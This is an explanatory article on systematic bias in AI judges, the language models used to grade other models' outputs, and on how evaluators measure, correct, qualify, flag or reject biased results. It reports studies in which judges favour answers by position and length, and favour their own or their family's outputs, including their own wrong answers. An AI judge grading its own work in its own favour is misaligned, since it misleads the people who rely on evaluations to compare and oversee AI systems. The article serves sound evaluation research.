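# Known bias in AI evaluation judges: how to disclose it, and when to qualify, flag or reject the result

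## What is an AI judge, and what counts as bias in its grades?

An AI judge is a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems. Researchers also call it an autograder or a model grader, and they call the practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot beats the old one can have a judge compare thousands of answers from both and count how often each wins. Some of the judge's mistakes skew its grades in a direction that researchers have measured. An evaluator who knows of such a bias has to decide whether to adjust the result, publish it with a warning, or withhold it.

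### Why models grade free text

A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test because each question has one right letter, but a free-text answer has no single right wording. Older automatic measures count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, which works badly when many different answers would be good. People can grade free-text answers, but this is slow and expensive.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed strong language models as substitutes for human graders and named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". They had already tried it in a blog post, and several other groups were using it too, but by their account nobody had yet studied it systematically. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. They then compared the verdicts of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model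 at the time, with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. When both are counted as ties, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans, compared with 33% for guessing. Agreement was close to 100% when one system was much better than the other, but about 70% when the two were close, which is when people most want a judge's help.

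The practice spread anyway. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The guide treats grading by a language model as an ordinary part of automated testing, and lists scale and consistency as strengths of automated tests.

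### Choosing, scoring and checking

Two invented chatbots, Alder and Birch, answer the question "Why does bread dough rise?" Alder says that yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, and that the stretchy gluten holds the bubbles in. Birch says that yeast gives off gas, which puffs up the dough.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives the question, both answers, and an instruction to name the better one or declare a tie. Here it would presumably pick Alder's.

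In *single-answer grading*, the judge receives one answer and a scale. It might give Alder's answer 9 out of 10 and Birch's answer 6 in a separate request.

A *rubric* splits the grade into checks written in advance. For this question, the checks could be whether the answer names yeast, names carbon dioxide, and explains what keeps the gas in the dough. Alder passes all three. Birch passes only the first, since "gas" is too vague for the second.

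Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Six systems make 15 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Single grades scale better, but Zheng and colleagues warned that they can miss small differences and may drift when the evaluator changes the judge model. Giving the judge a reference solution can reduce errors. When the same researchers had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution in the prompt, and in 3 of 20 with one.

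### Errors that average out and errors that do not

For a single answer, one can write the judge's grade as a sum:

grade = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random error. It raises some grades and lowers others, so it mostly cancels in an average over many answers. The noise in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so grading a hundred times as many leaves a tenth of the noise. Bias is systematic error. It shifts grades in the same direction each time, and grading more answers does not reduce it.

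Suppose people would prefer Alder's answers in 48% of cases if they read every pair, while a judge tends to pick Alder's in 54%. An evaluator runs 1,000 comparisons and gets 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 57%. The evaluator then runs 100,000, and the interval narrows to between 53.7% and 54.3%. The true figure of 48% is now even further outside the interval, because the usual confidence interval accounts only for random noise and not for the judge's bias.

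The standards literature makes the same distinction. A draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), warns that factors outside the statistical analysis, such as prompt format, may introduce "random or systematic variations". *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes judges' departures from the grading criteria as "predictable and structured", which makes them biases and may allow an evaluator to estimate them.

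Measuring "true quality" requires a standard, though, and for free text that standard is usually human opinion, which has its own biases. People often prefer longer answers too, so *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, compares a judge's preference for length with that of human graders. By that measure, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, have a slightly weaker preference for length than people do.

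Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested judges for twelve kinds of bias with an inexpensive method that needs no human graders. They altered an answer in a way that should not matter, for instance by padding it or adding a fake citation, and counted a changed verdict as a sign of bias. But a judge passes this test if it gives the same wrong verdict before and after the change. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* similarly argues that a test of self-consistency without correct labels cannot distinguish a biased judgment from one that was wrong to begin with.

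### When bias changes the ranking

Some biases do little harm to a comparison. Say that Alder deserves an average grade of 7.0 and Birch 7.2, and that the judge is half a point too generous to everybody. The published grades are 7.5 and 7.7. Both are wrong, and Birch is still ahead by the right margin. Now say that the judge is half a point too generous to Alder alone. The grades come out at 7.5 and 7.2, and Alder leads. In general:

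measured gap = true gap + (bias towards Alder − bias towards Birch)

The bracketed term is zero when the two biases are equal. Otherwise, the difference between them is added to the measured gap between the systems. This difference is called *differential bias*, and it reverses the ranking of the two systems whenever it favors the worse one and is larger than the true gap. Systems near the top of a leaderboard tend to be close together, so even a small differential bias can reverse their order.

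Equal generosity is harmless only when the grades are used to compare systems. If a buyer requires a grade of at least 7.5, the generous judge passes two systems that should have failed.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every system, so that differences in grading do not distort the comparison. This advice is sound but does not fully address differential bias, in which one judge with one prompt can still grade two systems by different standards, most obviously when the judge is one of the systems being graded.

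### Four biases by name

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, usually the first. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, and GPT-4 rated whichever came first as more detailed. They then made pairs of very similar answers by running GPT-3.5 twice on each question, and told the judges in the prompt to ignore the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so for only 24%.

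*Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to grade longer answers higher than their content warrants. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original, making each answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

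*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to grade its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines it more loosely, as favouring one's own outputs over those of other models. But a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. In an early study, Zheng and colleagues, who called it self-enhancement bias, found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave themselves more wins than humans gave them, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. With so little data, the researchers declined to say whether the effect was real.

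*Family preference* is a judge's tendency to favour models from its own developer or lineage. The literature does not always distinguish it from self-preference. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses "self-preference" to mean a judge's preference for its own model family. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) mentions "preference leakage" towards particular families. The distinction matters in practice because an evaluator who avoids letting a model grade itself may still choose a judge from the same family.

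The judges of 2023 are long out of date, but newer judges still show the first two biases. *PRIMEAPE* found that judges favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language it reports. Where human graders called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time. The size of the bias varies from judge to judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study with 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on only 17, a result within the range of chance. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey that still cites the 2023 warnings, concludes that evaluators have to check in each new setting whether the biases occur and how much they matter.

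These biases distort a ranking when they affect some systems more than others. Position bias does this if one system's answer always comes first. An evaluator can prevent this by assigning the order at random, or by running each comparison twice with the order swapped and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. Length bias hurts whichever system writes shorter answers. Self-preference and family preference favor the judge's own model or family whenever it is among the systems compared, and swapping the order doesn't correct them because they don't depend on position.

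### Four things to do with a biased result

In the Alder and Birch example, suppose the judge is also the model that Alder runs on. As before, Alder wins 54% of 1,000 comparisons. The evaluator suspects self-preference, so they have people grade a separate *validation sample* of 500 comparisons that the judge has also graded. The judge picks Alder 6 percentage points more often than the people do, give or take 4. (All these numbers are invented.) The evaluator now has four options.

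| Treatment | What the evaluator publishes |
|---|---|
| Correct | "Alder wins 48% of comparisons (95% interval 43% to 53%), after adjustment for the judge's estimated error." |
| Qualify | "Alder wins 54% of comparisons, except that the judge is Alder's own model and favoured Alder by about 6 points in a check against human graders. A bias of more than 4 points would reverse the result." |
| Flag | "Alder wins 54% of comparisons.†" The dagger is a standard mark for "judge related to a system under test". |
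| Reject | "These comparisons cannot show which system is better." Or nothing at all. |

Correction replaces the original number with a new one, whose interval is wider (ten points across instead of six) because it reflects the uncertainty in the 6-point estimate as well as the noise in the original comparisons. The new interval also contains 50%, so the evaluator can no longer say that either system is ahead.

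A qualified result keeps the original number and adds a named exception, so the reader knows what is wrong and how much it may matter. The 4 points in the example, the distance from 54% to an even split, are the *tipping point*, the amount of bias at which the reported conclusion would reverse. A reader who thinks the evaluator has overestimated the bias can see how far off the estimate would have to be for Alder to still be ahead.

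Flagging a result takes much less work. The evaluator only needs to know which model did the grading, not collect a validation sample, and can use the same mark on a thousand results. But the mark doesn't show whether the bias is half a point or twenty points, so readers have to guess its size.

An evaluator who rejects a result may still publish the raw grades for other researchers, provided that nobody presents them as a ranking. The same grades might also be good enough for another purpose, such as finding the questions on which both systems fail.

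### Two meanings of "qualified"

In guidance on AI evaluation, a qualified claim is one of limited scope. NIST released a draft guide for comment in January 2026, and the notice announcing it, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the guide is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. One of the guide's recommended practices concerns reporting qualified claims. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, summarises this advice as a warning against applying a benchmark score beyond its intended scope. For example, the evaluator of Alder and Birch would write that the result holds for short factual questions in English and does not extend to computer code or long conversations.

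"Qualified" is used here as auditors use it. An auditor who qualifies an opinion on a company's accounts approves them except for a known defect, which the opinion names. A qualified AI evaluation result is likewise accepted except for a known defect, which is stated with the result.

Limiting a claim's scope is easy to confuse with accounting for the judge's bias, and an evaluator can do the first carefully while leaving out the second. For example, the claim "On 1,000 short factual questions in English, Alder beat Birch" is properly scoped, but if the judge favours Alder by 6 points, it may well be false even for those 1,000 questions.

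## How large is self-preference, and how is it measured?

A judge may favour its own answers because they are the best, so researchers need an estimate of quality that does not come from the judge. Much of the disagreement about the size of self-preference comes from the different ways they obtain that estimate.

### Why the obvious measure fails

The obvious measure subtracts the grades a judge gives to other models from the grades it gives to itself:

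naive self-preference = average grade for own answers − average grade for others' answers

Suppose again that the judge is the model that Alder runs on, and that a careful panel of people has graded the same answers. Here are three invented cases:

| Case | People's grades (Alder, Birch) | Judge's grades (Alder, Birch) | Naive measure | Extra credit for Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder is better and the judge is fair | 8, 6 | 8, 6 | +2 | 0 |
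| Alder is worse and the judge favours it | 6, 7 | 7, 7 | 0 | +1 |
| They are equal and the judge is generous to both | 7, 7 | 8, 8 | 0 | 0 |

The naive measure shows a two-point bias where there is none, and no bias where Alder gets a point it didn't earn. Comparing only Alder's two grades is also misleading. In the last row, the judge gives Alder 8 and people give it 7, which suggests that the judge favours Alder by a point, although it is just as generous to Birch. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) finds one or other of these mistakes in much of the earlier work.

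In an influential paper, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied summaries of news articles and reported that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. They measured favouritism by comparing a judge's scores for its own summaries with its scores for other models' summaries, so their figures could partly reflect real differences in quality.

### Using other judges as the standard

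One fix is to have someone else judge the answers as well. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls these outside verdicts gold judgments, and defines self-preference as the score a judge gives its own responses minus the gold score for the same responses. If the gold judgments give a model a 70% win rate and the model gives itself 75%, its self-preference is 5 percentage points.

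The gold judgments came from a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was under test. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed the published data, looking at cases where most of the panel preferred the other model's answer. In these cases on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B still gave its own answers 39% of its vote on average, and Gemma-2-9B gave its own 44%.

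A panel of three models is cheap, but it has its own biases. If all three score long answers higher and the judge scores short ones higher, the gap between the panel's scores and the judge's will look like self-preference whenever the judge's own answers are short.

### Questions with a right answer

Some tasks have answers that can be checked without a panel. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions about facts (MMLU), and programming tasks that can be checked by running the code (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, with every pair shown in both orders. To separate deserved from undeserved preference, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

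Models that solved more problems also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tests. Most of this preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. On the other two tests, the strongest Qwen and Llama models were right between 81% and 89% of the time when they chose their own answers.

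The same study also found that when Qwen2.5-72B had got the answer wrong and the other model had got it right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. When they were wrong, stronger models tended to favour their own answers more than weaker ones did, although they were wrong less often.

One judge is right in 96.6% of its self-preferences but also prefers its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer is wrong. Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. For example, in a set of 200 pairs with one correct answer each, the judge's own answer might be correct in 190, and the judge might pick it in 186 of those. If it also picks its own answer in 8 of the 10 pairs where that answer is wrong, it prefers its own wrong answers 80% of the time, yet 186 of its 194 self-preferences, or 96%, are correct.

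Since strong models make few mistakes, the second percentage is based on few cases. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B was wrong on only 20 problems, and its average vote for itself on those was 54%, compared with 86% in the original test. Part of the gap presumably comes from the scoring. Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probability that the model gave to each vote, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues counted final verdicts, and treated a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win.

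### When the judge doesn't know the answer either

A wrong answer is also a sign that the judge found the question hard. The judge may then vote for its own answer because it can't tell which answer is right, not because of who wrote it.

Roytburg and colleagues devised a control for this. They take a question that the judge got wrong, keep the rival's better answer, and replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. Then they ask the judge to vote again:

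surplus = vote for own wrong answer − vote for another model's wrong answer

If a judge gives 50% of its vote to a wrong answer it wrote itself, and 45% when another model wrote the wrong answer, only 5 of those 50 points can be due to the judge having written the answer.

The researchers reran four earlier experiments with this control, on nine datasets and 16 models. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original methods measured exceeded the control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries from the 2024 paper, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed the opposite preference, voting for other models' inferior summaries more readily than for their own, by 18 to 23 points.

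Some of the effect remained after the control. On the factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B still had a surplus of 23 points and Qwen2.5-72B one of 19, so the larger models again did worse than most of the smaller ones. In maths, the surplus was negative for seven of the eleven judges in the paper's table (its text gives five). The control also changed which judges looked worst. In programming, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest self-preference scores before the control and the highest surplus after it.

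The control depends on finding a comparable wrong answer. If another model's wrong answer is cruder than the judge's own, as it might be, the judge would have good reason to reject it more often. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only wrong answers that matched the judge's, then only models of similar overall accuracy, and got consistent results with wider margins. For open-ended tasks, they still relied on models to decide which answer was worse. Nearly all their judges are now one or more generations old.

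The nine-tenths of the problem that the 10.4% excludes still matters to an evaluator publishing a ranking, because a judge that can't solve a question can distort the ranking without favouring any model. Suppose Alder and Birch are compared on 60 questions, of which Alder alone solved 30 and Birch alone solved the other 30, and the judge is the same model as Alder. On the 30 questions that Alder solved, the judge can solve them too, and it picks Alder 27 times. On the 30 that Alder failed, the judge guesses, and it picks Alder 15 times. Alder wins 42 to 18, when the fair result is 30 to 30. The judge would have picked an unrelated model's wrong answers just as often, so the surplus is zero.

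Roytburg and colleagues designed their control to find the cause of the error, and it does that better than the earlier methods. But the evaluator also needs to know the total error, because that determines how far the published score shifts. The cause matters mostly for choosing a remedy. For instance, hiding the author's style from the judge will not help if the judge can't do the maths.

One proposed remedy is to have judges write out long reasoning before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges backed fewer of their own mistakes when they did this. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the control, however, they found that reasoning helped only in some cases, and the Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more.

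### Estimating the bonus with a regression

Many evaluations have no right answers to check against, but do have some human grades. Spiliopoulou and colleagues, then at Amazon, use these in a regression, a statistical model that splits a judge's grade into parts:

judge's grade = judge's general level + (sensitivity × human grade) + self bonus + family bonus + noise

The general level takes care of judges that are lenient or strict with everybody. The sensitivity measures how closely the judge follows human opinion. What remains when the judge grades its own output is the self bonus, and the family bonus is the same thing for outputs of its relatives. (The full model also has a term for each aspect of quality, such as helpfulness or factual correctness.)

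The researchers give an example with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self bonus of 0.25. If people would score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. If people would score the judge's own answer only 0.2, the judge gives it 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, which is almost the same as the other model's 0.40 even though the bonus is still 0.25.

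Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also graded each answer. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, while two older Claude models gave theirs almost none. Llama 3 8B marked itself down, mainly because it graded its own answers harshly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

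The bonuses were small, but most grades fell between 0.90 and 1.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were about 0.02 apart, so a bonus of that size could determine which of the two came first.

The estimates held up when the researchers controlled for length, left out the two weakest models, or replaced the human grades with grades from unrelated models. But they still depend on the quality of the reference grades. All three people gave the same grade 81% of the time, but most grades were high, and a measure that allows for chance agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) averaged only 0.28. The method also assumes that judges otherwise have the same tastes as people. If a judge likes a certain style more than people do, and writes in that style, the regression will count the difference as self-preference. The self bonus would also include the effect of questions that the judge can't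 answer, because the regression has no control like the swapped wrong answers.

### Pairs of equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a fair judge has no reason to prefer its own. Yang and colleagues build their measure on this idea in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests and had two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade every answer out of 10. They counted two answers as equally good if their average grades were within 0.25 of each other.

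Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose itself both times. Because this could reflect a general liking for some style, they subtracted the rate at which the same judge chose one of two strangers' answers both times:

self-preference = rate of choosing itself twice − rate of choosing a given stranger twice

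Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself in 74% of pairs and a given other model in 43%, a difference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in 19% of pairs and a given other model in 42%, a difference of −23 points. The difference was statistically significant for 17 of the 20 models, and negative for nine of those 17. An evaluator who knows only that a judge graded its own model therefore can't be sure whether the bias raised or lowered the score.

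These numbers depend on an imperfect method of deciding which answers are equal in quality. The two grading models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Averaging their grades helps, and the main conclusions held when the researchers allowed gaps of up to 0.75, but some of the "equal" pairs surely weren't equal. When three experts sorted 1,000 of the hardest answers into groups of equal quality, they agreed with the automatic method on 80% of pairs. The method also relies entirely on grades from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's lower scores for its own answers may reflect a bias against itself or just a different assessment of their quality.

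Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could pick the better of two answers when the two were at least 2.5 points apart. Seven of the 20 judges were right less than 80% of the time, and four of those were close to guessing. Two of the four, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, are strong reasoning models, so the instruction to reply with a single letter may have caused their errors. Whatever the cause, a self-preference figure means little if the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones. The paper's breakdown by type of task is also unreliable, because its tables conflict. One gives a Qwen3 model a self-preference of 0.86 for text generation, and another gives it 0.336.

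The researchers then tried to reduce the bias in four of the models that favoured themselves most. They had each judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice instead of asking for one overall verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average and by 70% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so it must have fallen much less for the other three. All four still favoured themselves.

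### Does a rubric prevent it?

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges to see whether a checklist leaves less room for favouritism. In two of the three benchmarks, a program can verify the criteria. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems, for which the judge had to predict whether the code would pass each of 5,685 tests. The third, HealthBench, grades medical advice against human-written criteria, many of them subjective.

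The researchers looked only at checks that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

bias ratio = false passes for own answers (%) ÷ false passes for unrelated models' answers (%)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are the figures for four of the judges, with 95% intervals:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
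| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 doesn't by itself show how far a score has moved. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on LiveCodeBench, so it rarely passed bad code from anyone, and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. A judge that passes 10% of its own bad solutions and 0.5% of others' has a ratio of 20. A judge that passes 30% and 20% has a ratio of 1.5, although both judges pass about ten more bad solutions in every hundred when the solutions are their own.

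GPT-5's ratio might be high only because its mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the groups where GPT-5 wrongly passed any of its own answers. But they defined difficulty by how often all 12 judges went wrong, and GPT-5 may have blind spots that the others don't share. Only a control like the swapped-answer one would show whether GPT-5 also passes the same bugs in code it didn't write.

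On HealthBench, the researchers measured the bias in points on the final score, after removing each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9, while the bias barely changed Llama 4 Maverick's own score. HealthBench has no answer key, so these differences are relative to a majority vote of five judges. The judges favoured themselves most on criteria about communication and emergency referrals and on criteria that subtract points, and less on criteria about following instructions.

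On IFEval, where the researchers tested both methods, rubrics reduced self-preference compared with pairwise comparison. But simply asking the judge what fraction of the checks an answer met worked about as well.

### Current models and medical questions

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. The main measure compares two opinions of the same answer:

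rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect was just as large when the judges worked without a list of criteria.

Ansari and colleagues also calculated two other common measures from the same gradings, and the three often disagree:

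| Judge | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Share of rivals it ranked below itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra appears to favor itself least of all the judges in the study when bias is measured by scores, but it is one of the most biased when measured by rankings. The score measure compares raw grades from different judges, so a judge that is strict with everyone will appear to mark itself down, which may be what happened here. The share of rivals a judge ranks below itself has the same flaw as the naive measure, because it rises when a judge writes better answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly all its rivals, but the other judges also ranked it first overall.

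Rank bias avoids both problems, but its maximum depends on how the other judges rank a model's answers, and the paper's comparison of judges doesn't take this into account. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so it could move itself up by only about one place, and its bias of 0.97 is almost the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol had a bias of 2.94, but the other judges ranked it between fourth and fifth, so its bias could have been more than 3.5. Opus's lower figure therefore doesn't show that it is the fairer judge.

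The study also has no human standard yet, because the doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when Ansari and colleagues published. It instead compares each judge's rankings with those of the seven other models. If GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answers higher than the other judges do, Sol may be right and the others wrong, though it's hard to believe that all eight judges are right about their own answers.

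### Does it matter whether the judge knows who wrote the answer?

Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the questions with the name of the model on every answer. Self-preference shrank slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, although one would expect it to grow. The judges respond mostly to the text itself, perhaps to its style or the way it sets out its reasoning. Hiding the names, an obvious precaution, therefore leaves nearly all of the bias in place.

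Other researchers have found that labels naming a text's author matter a good deal. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2025), Saraf and colleagues showed three commercial judges blog posts with a true label, a false label or none. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to do the opposite, but both might only have been responding to the reputation of the names. Language models also wrote the posts, so a judge could have recognised its own style regardless of the label.

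Both findings can be true. Ansari and colleagues used only correct names, which add little if the judge already responds to the style. A false name conflicts with the style, so an experiment with false names can show how strongly a judge reacts to a label. But we can learn little from it about ordinary evaluations, in which nobody labels the answers falsely.

### Why a figure for one task may not hold for another

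Several of the studies tested the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and got different results, which could all be correct. The judge marked itself down by 23 points in Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs. Pombal and colleagues found that on programming tests it was 78% more likely to mark a failed check as passed if the code was its own, but that it showed no clear bias on their medical criteria.

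The judge's ability at the task is one reason for such differences. The more mistakes a judge makes, the more of its own it will overlook, so the same model can be safe for grading arithmetic and unsafe for grading law. The other systems in the comparison also matter, because a bias of two hundredths of a point is harmless unless two systems score that close together. The bias can also vary with the format. GPT-5.6 Sol's rank bias fell from 2.94 places on single medical questions to an average of 0.89 when it ranked whole consultations with a simulated patient. But the 30 medical specialties in the single questions made no clear difference, so not every change of subject requires a new measurement.

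The studies also disagree about whether better models are more biased judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models defended their mistakes more often, and large models had the largest surpluses in Roytburg and colleagues' factual test. But Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference, and the strongest model in the medical study did not have the largest bias. An evaluator therefore can't infer a judge's bias from its leaderboard rank.

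The early figures overestimated favouritism. In the controlled comparisons, the remaining effect was often a few points and sometimes zero, but it reached about 20 points for some large models on factual questions. The studies of newer models again report large effects, though without the swapped-answer control. Nobody has yet published a figure for a current judge that an evaluator could apply to a different test.

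### What a sound measurement gives the evaluator

An evaluator can disclose only what somebody has measured, so it helps to know what to ask for. Return to the validation sample from the Alder and Birch example, in which people and the judge, Alder's own model, both graded 500 comparisons. People preferred Alder in 240 and Birch in 260. The judge picked Alder in 202 of the 240 and also in 68 of the 260. The evaluator then takes the 260 comparisons that Alder lost, replaces Alder's answers with answers from a third model that people also ranked below Birch's, and finds that the judge prefers those 55 times. (The numbers are invented.)

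| Figure | Value | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 79% | (202 + 192) ÷ 500 |
| Undeserved wins for Alder | 26% | 68 ÷ 260 |
| Undeserved losses for Alder | 16% | 38 ÷ 240 |
| Net bias towards Alder | 6 points (95% interval 2 to 10) | (68 − 38) ÷ 500 |
| Surplus due to authorship | 5 points, on the comparisons Alder lost | (68 − 55) ÷ 260 |

The net bias is the figure to compare with Alder's published 54% win rate, because both are in the same units. It is smaller than the rate of undeserved wins because the judge also denied Alder some wins it had earned. Evaluators can most easily quote the agreement rate, but it would still be 79% if all the judge's mistakes had favoured Birch.

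The surplus measures how much the result would change if a different model had written the answers. The judge would have given about 55 of the 68 undeserved wins to another model's answers too, so most of them come from its difficulty in telling the answers apart. A judge from another company might have the same difficulty, so the evaluator would need to check that judge against the same human grades before relying on it.

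The figures hold for this version of the judge, with this prompt, on these questions and against Birch. If the evaluator adds a third chatbot, the judge's bias towards or against it is unknown, because the sample contains no human grades for its answers.

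## Can the bias be removed or corrected before results are published?

An evaluator who expects a biased judge can change the setup beforehand, for example by choosing a different judge or disguising who wrote each answer, or let the judge grade as usual and adjust the score afterwards. Changing the setup is usually cheaper because most of the changes need no human grades. But the tested methods leave some bias, and measuring how much requires human grades or an answer key.

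### A judge from another family

If Alder's own model is the judge, the evaluator can replace it with a model from a company that made neither chatbot. That rules out self-preference and family preference by definition. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), five AI judges and six clinicians graded about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of giving a higher score were 66% greater when the answer came from a model in its own family, and GPT-5's were 23% greater. For MedGemma, Google's medical model, the odds were 21% lower.

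An unrelated judge may still grade two systems by different standards. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark biology answers from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. According to the key, Google's Gemma 3 12B beat Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 percentage points. Mistral Large, which is related to neither model, put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points, and Gemma 4 31B, a newer relative of Gemma 3, put Qwen ahead by 11.5. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, and changing the judge's family made almost no difference.

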